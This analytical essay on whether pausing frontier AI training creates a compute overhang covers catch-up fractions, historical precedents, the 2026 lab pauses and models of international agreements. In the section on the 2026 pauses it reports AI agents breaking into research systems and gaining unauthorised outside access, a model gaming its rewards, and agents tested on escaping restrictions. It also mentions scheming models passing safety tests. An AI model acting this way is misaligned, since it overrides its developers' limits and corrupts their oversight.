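The supply of raw data would keep growing as people produced text, code and records of how they use AI systems. Better data selection might matter more. Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison in which most older web datasets were within a factor of three of each other in efficiency, while one newer dataset's creators claimed a tenfold gain. Researchers can do some of this selection work without training models, but they have to train models to find out whether a new dataset is better.

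Developers also need training environments, practice tasks with a built-in way of scoring a model's attempts. Start-ups now build these for AI companies. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists a guide to the business based on interviews with 18 people. Under a cap, developers could immediately use new environments to train models of the permitted size. Under a complete halt, someone would have to pay start-ups to build environments that couldn't be used for training until the halt ended. A rich laboratory might do so if it knew when that would be.

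Skilled staff are the input most likely to shrink during a long pause. By one estimate, OpenAI's workforce has been growing 1.7-fold a year and Anthropic's threefold, and neither company would need to hire at that rate if it could not train new models. AI Impacts expects people to leave the field more slowly than money does, and to return more slowly too. If students expected a ban to last more than a few years, fewer would choose the field. A pause of one or two years would probably have little effect on the workforce, especially if companies kept their researchers busy with existing models and smaller experiments.

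### What two years would add

Suppose a government stops developers from training larger models for two years. If training compute kept growing fivefold a year and methods kept improving threefold a year, effective compute would grow by (5 × 3)², or 225-fold. Suppose instead that the budget for a training run stayed fixed, so training compute grew only through better chips, at 1.49-fold a year, and that methods improved at a third of their usual speed. Three years of research would then deliver one normal year's threefold gain, so methods would improve by the cube root of 3, or about 1.44-fold, each year. Effective compute would grow by (1.49 × 1.44)², or 4.6-fold.

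The table adds some cases in between. The two rows about chip sales and chip spending start from the world's stock at the end of 2025.

| What happens to compute | Growth in compute over two years | Growth from methods over two years | Growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute stays on trend | 25× | 9× (usual speed) | 225× |
| Training compute stays on trend | 25× | 2.1× (a third of usual speed) | 52× |
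| Chip sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year | 6.8× | 9× | 61× |
| Yearly spending on chips stays flat | 3.5× | 9× | 31× |
| Budget for a single run stays flat | 2.2× | 9× | 20× |
| Budget for a single run stays flat | 2.2× | 2.1× | 4.6× |

The result depends most on the assumption about compute. Replacing the fivefold trend with a flat budget cuts the total from 225 to 20, while assuming slower progress in methods cuts it to 52. Better chips account for only a small part of the fivefold trend, so the main uncertainty is how much companies would keep spending.

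The usual speed of algorithmic progress is uncertain. With flat spending on chips, the total would be 15-fold if methods improve 2.1-fold a year and 56-fold if they improve fourfold. At 60-fold a year, it would be about 12,500-fold and the assumptions about chips would be unimportant, which is one reason to be careful about applying that estimate to a pause.

The figure of 225 is also too high because training compute has been growing faster than the world's stock of chips. This is possible only if developers train for longer or give their largest runs a bigger share of the chips. A developer could do either on the day before a pause, so the delay would not cause that part of the increase.

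The jump in effective compute at the end of a two-year pause would also be smaller than the total that accumulates during it. Under a cap, developers would already be using most of the better methods in models of the permitted size. If spending on chips was somewhere between flat and its present trend, the jump would be about 3.5- to 7-fold, plus any gains from methods that work only in larger runs. Under a ban on all training, none of the new methods would be in use yet, but researchers would find fewer of them. If they worked at a third of the usual speed, which is only a guess, the jump would be about 7- to 14-fold. Developers normally gain about 15-fold in a single year, so on these assumptions a two-year pause would store up less than one year of ordinary progress.

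## Whether capability catches up after a delay

The second premise of the overhang argument is that after a long pause, developers would quickly turn the effective compute they had gained into stronger models. They could have several times as much as when the pause began and still need years to make good use of it. Nobody has stopped frontier AI training for long enough to find out, so most of the evidence is indirect.

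### Two models of what happens afterwards

Zach Stein-Perlman, writing for AI Impacts, compares two simple models. In the first, progress resumes at its old rate, so a one-year pause makes every later level of capability arrive a year late. In the second, developers eventually catch up to where they would have been without the pause. He thinks the truth lies somewhere between the two but doesn't know where.

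Which model is more accurate depends on what drives progress. Chips and published methods may keep improving even while a particular developer pauses. If they matter most, a developer that paused can use those improvements and will catch up. But if developers advance mainly by learning from their previous system, a developer that paused has to resume from where it stopped.

Stein-Perlman also graphs either capability or the size of the largest training run against time. A red curve shows growth without a pause, and three others show growth with one. After the pause, the purple curve rises steeply until it almost rejoins the red one. The green curve climbs only as fast as before, so it stays behind by the full length of the pause. The blue curve runs between them, closing only part of the gap.

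The catch-up fraction measures how much of the time lost to a pause developers later make up. If a pause lasts T months and leaves them D months behind where they would otherwise have been once progress has returned to normal, the fraction is 1 − D/T. It is 0 if the full delay remains and 1 if none of it does. In the earlier example, a 12-month pause delayed a dangerous level of capability by four months, so the catch-up fraction was two-thirds.

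The same catch-up fraction can produce a gradual or an abrupt rebound, because developers can win back the same six months over a year or over a few weeks. If the recovery takes R months and the catch-up fraction is c, developers make R + cT months' worth of normal progress in R months, so their average speed is 1 + cT/R times normal. The table shows this speed for a 12-month pause, using illustrative fractions for the three curves.

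| Curve | Catch-up fraction | Lasting delay | Average speed over a 12-month recovery | Average speed over a 3-month recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 | 12 months | Normal | Normal |
| Blue | 0.5 | 6 months | 1.5× normal | 3× normal |
| Purple | 0.9 | About 1 month | 1.9× normal | 4.6× normal |

The overhang objection is strongest when a high fraction of the delayed progress is recovered quickly. Stein-Perlman notes that uncertainty about this recovery also affects whether a leading laboratory gives up its lead by pausing. If catch-up is nearly complete, the laboratory can pause and return to roughly the position it would have held. Someone who warns that a pause would cause a sharp rebound and that the leader would permanently lose its lead needs to explain why the leader would not share in the rebound.

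By the earlier estimates of the build-up, a two-year ban on all training would store up between 0.7 and 1 year of ordinary progress. This suggests a rough upper limit on the catch-up fraction of between about a third and a half, even if developers could use everything at once. The fraction could be higher if researchers kept finding methods at their usual speed, or if investors spent more after the pause than they would have without one.

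### What more chips cannot shorten

Stein-Perlman asks how much weaker than GPT-4 a model would have been if someone had trained it with the same amount of compute in 2018. If only a little weaker, compute was the main thing researchers lacked, and a developer with a large stock of new chips could catch up quickly. If much weaker, researchers learned something in the intervening years that more chips could not have replaced. He asks the same question about a training run of 10^28 operations done now instead of in a few years.

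The better methods found since 2018 explain part of any difference, and researchers could keep finding some of these during a pause. But they could not gain experience from training the intermediate models. Stein-Perlman expects a training run of 10^28 operations to go better if the developer did one of 10^27 a year earlier, though he can't say how much. The smaller run lets engineers find faults and check their forecasts before they commit ten times as much compute.

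A company that came out of a pause able to train a model 30 times larger would have to decide whether to do so in one step. Training a model of intermediate size first would take months, but a failed run could waste billions of dollars, so the company would have both financial and safety reasons to be patient. OpenAI took an intermediate step in August 2026. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it used smaller runs to study the model's behaviour and check its safeguards.

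Developers also need time to prepare what the model will learn from. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that by spring 2026 the company was producing training environments faster than it could vet them. Software flagged suspicious environments, but a person had to judge each flag. In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production training environments for about a month and rebuilt the system that ran them. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could earn by cheating, and put those environments back into use only after repairs.

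More chips would have let Anthropic run more automated checks, but would not have added people to judge the results. Human reviewers had already dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, so faulty environments stayed in training too long.

Some of this work could go ahead during a pause. Anthropic asked the people who had built the environments to use the freeze to test and fix them. But some faults appear only when a model trains in the environment and finds a way to cheat, and a stronger model may find a way that weaker ones missed. Developers would probably finish a long pause with a large collection of environments and then discover that many of them needed more work.

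The training run also takes time because it is a long series of steps, each starting from the result of the last. Extra chips can process more examples at each step, but the benefit eventually shrinks. In reinforcement learning, the model also has to finish an attempt before anyone can score it, which may take hours on a long task. Mistakes add more time. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview after noticing that the model was learning to game its rewards.

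Then the developer has to test the result. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before it moves from staff to the public. OpenAI acknowledges that its new requirements slow its releases. But a developer can cut testing short, unlike the training steps, and a company that feared its rivals after a pause would be tempted to do so. If it did, it would recover faster but lose some of the safety evidence that the pause was meant to provide.

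Development steps that more chips can't speed up could slow a rebound in capability after a delay. Suppose a new generation of models takes 12 months to build, and more chips can speed up only four months of that work. Even with unlimited chips, the developer would still need eight months per generation, so it could produce generations at most 1.5 times as fast.

This limits how soon the next model arrives but not how much stronger it is. If the developer successfully skips the intermediate sizes, it may have nothing new to show for eight months and then produce a model two generations ahead. The recovery would look fairly slow when measured by the calendar, even though the new model would be a large jump from the previous one.

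### What developers lose by standing still

A pause also interrupts several ways in which AI progress leads to more progress. Stein-Perlman lists revenue from products, which developers can spend on the next model, and excitement, which attracts investors and researchers. Models also help with research and generate useful data, either directly or through conversations with users. He thinks these effects speed up progress on balance, so a developer that misses some of them during a pause is less likely to catch up fully. But he notes that frightening capabilities may lead the public or governments to hold AI back, and a pause would delay that reaction too.

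Models' help to researchers has grown quickly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that until June the company's coding agents worked fewer total hours than its research staff. By mid-August the agents were doing 3.1 standard workdays for every day of human work, and the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of model output a day at customer prices.

These figures measure how much work the agents do, which is easier to count than progress. Over the preceding six months, researchers had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI expects overall progress to grow more slowly than its usage figures, because the work that agents do worst will take up more of researchers' time and become the new bottleneck. A shortage of computing power may also hold researchers back more.

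Still, researchers who had to stop training in January would have spent the summer using January's agents. Suppose each year's new model makes research 30% faster than the previous year's. After two years, researchers who hadn't paused would work at about 1.7 times their original speed, while those who had paused would still work at the original speed and would have to build a much better model before they could work any faster.

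Developers would still get some feedback from products during a training pause, because they could keep selling their existing models. A release delay has nearly the opposite effect, since the developer's researchers still benefit from its newest model but the developer can't earn money by selling it to the public.

Feedback makes complete catch-up less likely while AI only assists human researchers. It could make complete catch-up more likely if the first model trained after a pause could do most AI research by itself. The developer could then run many copies of that model on the chips that had accumulated during the pause, and research might go faster than ever. So a small catch-up fraction after a pause with today's models would be weak evidence about a pause that ended just short of automated research.

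### Precedents in other technologies

Jeffrey Heninger, also at AI Impacts, looked for historical cases in which a technology had caught up after a pause. He examined several hundred graphs from two collections. The first was the Santa Fe Institute's Performance Curve Database, whose 135 entries mostly track how much of a product manufacturers made and what it cost. The second was a set of 21 case studies, most based on record performances, that AI Impacts had compiled for a study of sudden technological jumps.

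He looked for a graph with a clear upward trend, a flat stretch, and then rapid growth back to the trend. When he found one, he checked whether something outside the technology had caused the pause and whether a better input had caused the recovery. In AI the input would be chips. He also tried to think of technologies that governments had banned and later allowed again.

The closest match was the land speed record, the highest speed anyone has reached in a vehicle on land over a kilometre or a mile. After the war diverted industry to other work in 1939, drivers set no new records until 1947 and made no significant progress until 1963. Engineers had developed jet engines for military aircraft, but private buyers could not easily get them until after the Boeing 707 airliner entered service in 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car took the record for the first time, and the record rose extremely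 fast for two years. It did not quite catch up with the trend of 1920 to 1940 before another pause.

This shows that a better input can develop outside a field and cause a burst of progress once people in the field adopt it. But the burst came 18 years after the war ended, so it is a poor example of an immediate jump after a restriction ends. Heninger also notes that record-breaking cars attract little money, with even the most expensive costing millions or tens of millions of dollars. He suggests that if more had depended on the record, someone might have put a jet engine in a car earlier and made the growth smoother.

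Optical fibre came much closer to the pattern Heninger was looking for. Its capacity, measured as bandwidth multiplied by distance, rose steadily, stalled, and then climbed quickly back to the old trend. Most new generations of the technology needed one major change, but the fourth needed three at once, so it arrived late and brought a larger improvement. The record energies of particle accelerators also rose in waves, as physicists exhausted one design and moved to another. Heninger set both cases aside because technical difficulties caused the pauses, so they provide little evidence about a pause that a government imposes.

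Prohibition in the United States fits better as a policy, because the country banned alcohol in 1920 and allowed it again in 1933. Industrial methods improved greatly during the ban, and other countries kept making alcohol, so American producers should have had better techniques to adopt when it ended. Heninger couldn't find comparable figures for production costs before and after. Estimates show that Americans drank less after the ban than before it, which he takes as a sign that alcohol did not suddenly become much cheaper. This evidence is indirect, because a change in drinking habits or the poverty of the 1930s could also have reduced consumption.

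Heninger also considered what people expect from nuclear power. Reactors were getting cheaper in the 1960s until stricter safety rules helped drive up construction costs. Supporters of nuclear power hope that looser rules could cut costs by a factor of ten, to their 1960s level. If they believed in full catch-up, they would extend the old trend to the present and expect costs to fall by a factor of about a million. Heninger admits that extending the trend so far is probably unreasonable, and he fitted it to only four years of data, from 1963 to 1966. The comparison is a useful reminder that people rarely assume full catch-up in other fields, but it doesn't measure what would happen if the rules changed.

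Heninger concluded that technologies do not typically develop an overhang after a pause imposed from outside. He thought that if governments ended a pause on AI, progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate than before. He added that governments seldom end such pauses completely. He still considered an overhang plausible and worth worrying about, but did not expect one by default.

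### How much the precedents can tell us

A reader of Heninger's article objected that AI may differ from most technologies. Most are held back by research on the technology itself, so if researchers stop, there is nothing to catch up with. AI's main constraint may be computing power, which will keep getting cheaper during a pause. The objection is serious because more than half of the world's AI compute is already outside the frontier laboratories. If it is right, AI would resemble the record-breaking cars, whose engines improved because airlines and air forces wanted them.

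Another reader proposed naval shipbuilding as a precedent. In the early 1920s the main naval powers agreed to limit their fleets and almost stopped building battleships. The treaty lapsed in 1936, and aircraft had improved a great deal by then. The reader counted a small escort carrier as 30% of a full-sized one and calculated that the American carrier fleet grew about eightfold between the country's entry into the Second World War and 1945.

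Heninger found figures for the total tonnage of the great powers' navies. They seemed to show a rebound for the United States and perhaps Italy, but not for the others. A writer on naval history then persuaded him that the figures were unreliable, because they mixed warships with support vessels and seemed to be wrong by a factor of ten in places.

The same writer argued that the United States built so many carriers because it was at war, and that with neither the treaties nor the war it would have had no more than 30 full-sized carriers by 1945. The growth in numbers was therefore due more to wartime spending than to anything that had accumulated under the treaty. Aircraft are a more convincing parallel with AI chips, because they improved while shipbuilding was restricted and made each new carrier far more useful. The case suggests that very fast growth could follow a pause that ends in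 a war, but that much of it would come from the war.

Heninger's negative result is also weaker than several hundred graphs might suggest. A graph can count against catch-up only if an outside event paused the technology and then stopped holding it back, and he doesn't say how many of his graphs meet that condition. If five did, and catch-up follows one in five such pauses, he would have had about a one in three chance of finding no examples.

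Searching graphs by shape also favours cases of complete catch-up. If a technology made up a third of a two-year pause, the rebound would be hard to see in yearly figures, and harder still in a list of records set at irregular intervals. Many of the graphs had no clear trend to return to. Stein-Perlman doubted that good precedents exist, because the ideal one would be a technology whose developers had steadily increased something like training compute until an outsider stopped them.

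The search is fairly good evidence against assuming that capability will fully return to its old trend. It is much weaker evidence against partial catch-up, which is more likely given the estimates of the build-up.

### The AI pauses of 2026

Developers halted some frontier training in 2026 for safety reasons. On 20 July OpenAI discovered that its agents had broken into its own research systems while attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI shut down the service that ran code during training and restored it with tight restrictions. It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August.

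For several weeks that summer, Anthropic stopped training unreleased models in its riskier environments, after its models had gained unauthorised access to outside computers. By the end of August it had resumed most of its reinforcement learning. Some environments were still paused until a person could review them or a new version of the software that monitors for misbehaviour was ready.

OpenAI then stopped again in September, when a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI restarted training its most capable models on 1 October. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, and OpenAI used it to have teams of agents try to escape from its restricted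 systems and to fix the weaknesses they found.

These pauses were all too short to test whether capability catches up. At the usual rate of about 15-fold a year, effective compute would grow by about 11% in two weeks, and by only about a third over the whole period from 20 July to 28 August. Developers usually go months between major releases, so outsiders could not tell a model that had caught up from one that was a few weeks late.

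OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) describes its training run as OpenAI's largest ever, on more than 100,000 chips. OpenAI had already trained a version of Astra that it was able to assess in early August, so the release isn't evidence of a rapid rebound. *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a commentary from the time, makes a similar point about Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had just released but had probably finished training well before. It also notes that neither company had stopped completely.

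OpenAI published figures on where its computing power went instead. On 7 August it tightened the rules for Astra because the model might be able to carry out very serious cyberattacks. OpenAI reports that over the next week, the chips assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%, while those assigned to other models rose by 17.2%. The increase offset about 85% of the fall. These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the chips in the analysis, and that total use fell by only about 2%.

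A government that restricts only the strongest models should therefore expect developers to move their chips to other models. Their researchers would keep running experiments and would lose less of the experience they need for the next large run. I expect a higher catch-up fraction after a partial restriction than after a halt on all training, although a single week's shift can't show how much of that experience carries over to the strongest models.

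OpenAI's halts also changed how it trains models. It now keeps frontier training cut off from the live internet and requires more evidence of good behaviour during training. OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring used computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models used to produce their output. If such measures slow development after a pause, the delay can keep growing after training resumes, which makes the catch-up fraction negative. Developers might have adopted the same measures without stopping, in which case the pause didn't cause the extra delay. To measure catch-up, researchers would need a much longer halt and regular scores for a developer's internal models from before the halt began until well after it ended.

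## How delays end and what rivals do meanwhile

The overhang argument's third premise is that the delay ends suddenly, but it could also end gradually or never end. A government might lift the restriction overnight or in steps, for example by raising a cap on training compute every few months. A developer might also evade the restriction by training a forbidden model in secret or by moving to a country without the rule.

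The argument holds only if a restriction is lifted overnight or someone evades it. If a cap rises gradually, the schedule determines how fast developers can scale up, however many chips they own. If a restriction never ends and nobody can evade it, the overhang may grow enormous, but nobody can use it to build a stronger model. As Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Impacts points out, what developers would do without a restriction doesn't matter if they can't escape it.

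If a delay is lifted overnight, every developer is freed at the same moment, and people can usually see it coming. A developer that evades the delay has only the chips it can hide, so its jump in capability may be smaller, but nobody else gets any warning.

### Why restrictions tend to last

Jeffrey Heninger, who found little historical evidence of catch-up, thinks this is partly because of how governments regulate. In his article for AI Impacts, he argues that legislators and agencies have a mandate to make rules when problems arise, but much less incentive to repeal them. Rules rarely have expiry dates. Governments are also likely to extend a temporary ban, because the coalition that won it will still exist when it is due to expire and will only have to defend the status quo. The industry that opposed the ban will probably have less money and influence than when it began.

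Even when a ban ends, governments rarely restore the earlier freedom. Heninger's example is recombinant DNA research, which combines genetic material from different organisms. In 1974 the US National Academy of Sciences called a temporary halt to experiments because some might create biological hazards. The following year, a conference at Asilomar in California replaced the halt with strict guidelines that prohibited some experiments and gave recommendations for others. Regulators have since relaxed some of these rules, but they are still stricter than before the halt. OpenAI's pause of September 2026 ended similarly, on a much smaller scale, when the company resumed training without access to the live internet.

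AI companies would probably keep more influence than Heninger expects of a banned industry, because they could go on selling their existing models. His reasons also apply mainly to laws within one country. Agreements between countries may be more fragile, because either party can end one alone, while repealing a law takes a majority. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario written as a recommendation, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the project rejected a complete and permanent pause partly because it expected the pause to fall apart within a few years or decades. It also doubted that a pause could stop every covert project.

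Stein-Perlman thinks a cap on training compute could plausibly end suddenly, though this is far from inevitable. The government might let it expire on a set date, or it might lapse once a stated condition is met. The government might repeal it because people changed their minds about the dangers of AI or the effects of the policy. A rival's success might end it by causing a panic like the one that followed the Soviet launch of Sputnik. A court might rule it illegal. The people who write a cap can choose its expiry date and conditions, but they have little control over courts or foreign breakthroughs.

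### The fear of a permanent pause

Matthew Barnett and Nick Bostrom have the opposite worry, that a short pause could become permanent and people would lose whatever good advanced AI would have done. This worry and the overhang worry are both reasonable, but they can't both come true of the same pause, because developers can use the overhang to jump ahead only if the pause ends.

A pause can't both last forever and end overnight, so a critic who counts the harms of both outcomes has to weight each harm by its probability. If a pause has a 20% chance of never ending, a 30% chance of ending overnight and a 50% chance of ending in steps, the critic should count 20% of the permanent loss and 30% of the danger from a sudden jump.

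Both harms can occur if a pause lasts for decades and then collapses. People would miss most of the benefits for a generation and then face a very large jump in capability. But for pauses of a few years, measures that prevent a permanent pause tend to make a sudden end more likely, and vice versa. An expiry date makes a permanent pause less likely, but it is the first item on Stein-Perlman's list of sudden endings. If the law keeps the pause in force until developers prove their systems safe, the pause can't lapse by accident, but it may never end.

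### Lifting a pause in steps

A cap that rises on a published schedule reduces both risks. If a government raised the cap by 50% every quarter, the largest permitted training run would grow about fivefold a year, the same pace as before any pause. Suppose developers ended a two-year pause with enough chips for runs seven times larger than the cap, and their supply kept growing 2.5-fold a year. The gap would halve each year, so the cap would take nearly three years to catch up. Until then, training compute would grow no faster than it did before the pause, though better methods could still speed up progress.

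Stein-Perlman recommends either a rising cap or audits of training runs, with safety tests as part of the audits. A government could combine them by raising the cap only when models trained at the current level pass the tests. When the delay ends would then depend on safety evidence, although a scheming model might pass the tests.

Another possibility is to restrict how developers use their chips. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests rules for US companies once AI can fully automate software engineering. Each company would have to use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% to make models more capable. Companies would have to publish the code and results of the safety research, with limited exceptions. A regulator would not need to decide which projects were really about safety, because a company that used its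 safety compute to improve its models would pay the whole cost and share the benefits with its competitors.

Such a rule keeps the chips in use, but it doesn't remove the compute overhang, because a developer could switch them back to capability research when the rule ended. It does stop the overhang from growing relative to the research it allows, since that research can expand with the developer's stock of chips, whereas under a fixed cap every new chip adds to the gap. A company that would otherwise devote half its compute to capability research, but may use only 5%, could expand that research tenfold on the day the rule ended, whether the rule had lasted one year or five. Regulators could make the jump smaller by raising the share in steps.

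The rule would need further restrictions to work, because a company might pay an outside customer to generate training data with its models and then buy the data back. The AI Futures Project would therefore forbid companies from buying AI-generated data or training on data from their customers. Companies could also generate data during a complete halt and use it when training resumed.

The group thinks a limit on risk would be better still, if governments could enforce it well. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the risk from each company, and the company would have to keep it below a limit such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month. Companies could then move faster when they had strong evidence of safety. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues would also move resources from the riskiest research to safer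 automation and wider use of existing AI, but only after automated AI research passed a threshold at which it was likely to pose severe risks. They aren't certain that slowing down is worth the drawbacks.

### Unused compute under an international agreement

The AI Futures Project's plan for an agreement with China would let a great deal of compute accumulate. From about 2030, the two countries would restrict software improvements but keep building chips. The project hopes developers can make models more capable by running larger systems whose reasoning people can still read, which may be safer than relying on new methods.

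Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* compares this to stopping a fire at the city gates while filling the city with flammable buildings. Zvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, attributes the worry to Tom Davidson. The AI Futures Project's own figures imply that the world's compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The group also estimates that an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, would go about five times as fast with each tenfold increase in compute. On these estimates, an explosion that would have taken a year would take about two weeks if the agreement collapsed in 2033, and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040.

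The software would also be ready. The agreement would require companies to publish new algorithms, and an international body would decide which were too dangerous to use. A country that broke the agreement could immediately use every forbidden method that others had published.

These speeds depend heavily on how much research speeds up with extra compute. If quadrupling compute only doubled the speed of research, as some models of AI progress assume, an explosion in 2040 would take about four days. That would still leave other countries very little time to react.

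The AI Futures Project recognises the problem and proposes that each country keep its data centres where the other can destroy them, perhaps with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. Forethought doubts that the threat to destroy them would be credible. A country that caught the other cheating would have to give up nearly all its own AI infrastructure, and the cheater might already have copied its model elsewhere. To stop the cheater from rebuilding, both countries might also have to destroy their chip factories and much of the rest of their automated industry. If leaders hesitated for a few days, they could act too late.

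Forethought prefers halting the construction of data centres and chip factories while letting software improve slowly. It argues that governments could allow more chips later if the halt turned out to be a mistake, but would find it very hard to destroy valuable data centres. The drawback is that new methods leak to covert projects more easily than chips do.

A third option is to change what the new chips can do. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, members of a research group propose that manufacturers stop making chips suitable for training frontier models and instead make chips that can only run approved models, while owners gradually retire the older ones. They think such a pause could last a decade or more. If it worked, it would leave little compute overhang at the end, as a ban on chip production would, but businesses would still get cheaper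 computing for the models they already had.

### Why an agreement gets harder to keep

Growing compute also makes cheating more attractive while an agreement is in force. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) analyzes a leading country and a follower that both stop improving their AI models but continue safety research. He assumes that compute doubles every six months and that quadrupling it makes research twice as fast.

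The follower starts six months behind. If it secretly resumes, it needs 12 months to catch up with the halted leader. This takes longer than six months because the follower gets about 81% of its initial progress by copying the leader, and has less to copy as it gets closer. If both sides comply for a year, the follower is no closer, but it has four times as much compute and could catch up in 8.6 months. After two years, it would need 5.7 months.

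This catch-up time is also the time the leader has to discover the violation and restart its own programme. Gan values the outcome for a country at 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats and the other doesn't respond, and 1.0 if both race. Suppose a cheater caught in time also gets 1.0. Cheating is then worse on average than complying if the chance of being caught in time is at least 32%.

To keep that chance at 32% as the window shrinks, the countries have to detect violations faster, which costs more. Each gains 1.5 from cooperating instead of racing, so neither will pay more than that. The table's results are in the same units.

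| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Each country's monitoring cost | Gain left after monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | 0.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 0.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 0.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | −0.30 |

The gain runs out at month 18.9, when the response window has fallen to 6.9 months. After that, the countries could still deter cheating, but they would rather race than bear the burden of doing so. The limit comes at month 10.9 if either the leader needs two months to restart or compute doubles every three months instead of six.

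If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation lasts much longer, until month 31.8. By then, the follower would need more time to catch up than remains in the planned 36-month pause. If monitoring costs twice as much, cooperation never starts. An agreement that also commits the follower to match the leader's safety research lasts until month 25.5, because the commitment makes cooperation safer and therefore more valuable.

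Countries with similar amounts of compute have less time to respond. At the start of the pause, a follower six months behind but with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which is more than either country would pay at the baseline cost.

Gan stresses that these inputs are illustrative, and he chose them without evidence of what governments want, so month 18.9 is not a forecast. He also treats losing the lead during the pause as decisive, although in his main example the leader would still reach the final level of capability first. And 32% is only enough to make cheating not worth the risk, and a country that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three.

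The direction of the effect is more reliable than the date, but it depends on compute continuing to grow. If the countries also froze their stocks of chips, the response window wouldn't shrink.

An illegal training run also becomes easier to hide as the number of chips grows. The Mint article predicts that an evader would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. At the end of 2025, a hidden cluster equivalent to 300,000 H100s would have been about 1.5% of all AI chips sold. After two more years of rapid growth, it would be about 0.2%.

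### When one country waits alone

A country that pauses without an agreement has no deal to enforce, but its rivals keep working. In Gan's model, a follower that starts only six months behind catches up after the leader pauses for 12 months. If the leader slows down instead of stopping, it can stay ahead by spending about 0.85% of its compute on capability research, but with almost no margin.

The AI Futures Project would like most of the slowdown to come late, when AI is more dangerous and also more useful for safety research. Gan finds this can be a mistake if a rival doesn't slow down. In a scenario with an 80% chance of global catastrophe when both countries race, a monthly risk ceiling on the leader raises the chance to 97%, because the follower catches up when AI is most dangerous. Limiting the leader's capability research to 5% of its compute throughout, with 25% for safety, lowers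 the chance from 80% to 41%. Both results assume the danger ends when the first country finishes.

How long the United States could wait depends on how much Chinese developers rely on American work. The newsletter ChinaTalk estimates that China is six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow the United States. The first estimate draws on Epoch AI's finding that Chinese models trail the American frontier by about seven months on average. Epoch AI dates models by public release, but American companies often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, so ChinaTalk's author would add two months.

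The larger figure comes mostly from work by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. The leading American developers have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones. The institute calculated from the past relationship between compute and capability that this should put the American developers about 13 months ahead. That fits the growth rates given earlier, at which effective compute grows 16-fold in just over a year.

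The institute then estimated that Chinese developers win back about 6.5 months by distillation, which means training their models on the outputs of stronger ones. It relied partly on DeepSeek's experiments with its R1 model, and ChinaTalk's author acknowledges that such evidence is scarce. The author suspects that following the leader gains Chinese companies more than 6.5 months, because they can also use methods others have proved and buy last year's training data more cheaply.

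ChinaTalk uses these figures to assess two ways for the United States to slow down. In the first, the government limits inputs such as compute or the use of AI in research. American companies would lose part of their lead but probably not all of it. If a 16-fold advantage in compute gives a lead of 13 months, giving up half of their compute would shorten the lead by about three months, and giving up nine-tenths would shorten it by about 11. They would lose less if Chinese developers also slowed down because they had less to copy.

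In the other case, companies wait longer before releasing each model. If they add six months, Chinese developers also wait six months longer for new models to learn from. ChinaTalk expects the true gap to stay about the same or widen.

American companies are trying to stop distillation, and success would change the estimate. Anthropic reports early evidence that its defences have cut the data others can harvest by 90% to 99%, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. If the defences last, the American lead should grow, but a later American pause would slow Chinese developers less, because they would already rely more on their own research.

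A larger lead may still not persuade American officials to wait. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the country needed to be, and nobody had a clear answer. In *China’s AI runs on American chips*, Rodriguez reports that David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, argued that "every month counts" because the lead was only six to nine months. Beijing also rejected a recent American call to slow down, according to the Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*.

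Companies face the same pressure over shorter periods. Rodriguez (2026) points out in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that while one company holds back, its rivals can release better models and attract its customers, investors and researchers. A developer that has lost its lead has a strong reason to use every spare chip as soon as it can.

Rivalry therefore makes a delay more likely to end suddenly, but it may also make it end sooner. If fear of a rival cut a two-year ban on all training to one year, the earlier estimates imply that the shortened ban would build up an overhang of only four to six months of ordinary progress. A long agreement that held rivals back and then collapsed, as Forethought fears, could allow a much larger jump in capabilities.

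## Whether faster catch-up is more dangerous

If a delay ends suddenly and developers make up much of the lost time, they pass through the same levels of capability as they would have without the delay, but in fewer months. Whether that raises the chance of catastrophe depends on how hazard changes with the speed of progress.

### Speed and hazard

Suppose progress runs at v times its normal speed and the hazard in each month is proportional to v^a. Crossing a fixed range of capability takes time proportional to 1/v. The total hazard is the monthly hazard multiplied by that time, so it is proportional to v^(a − 1). Faster progress therefore lowers the total hazard if a is below 1 and raises it if a is above 1.

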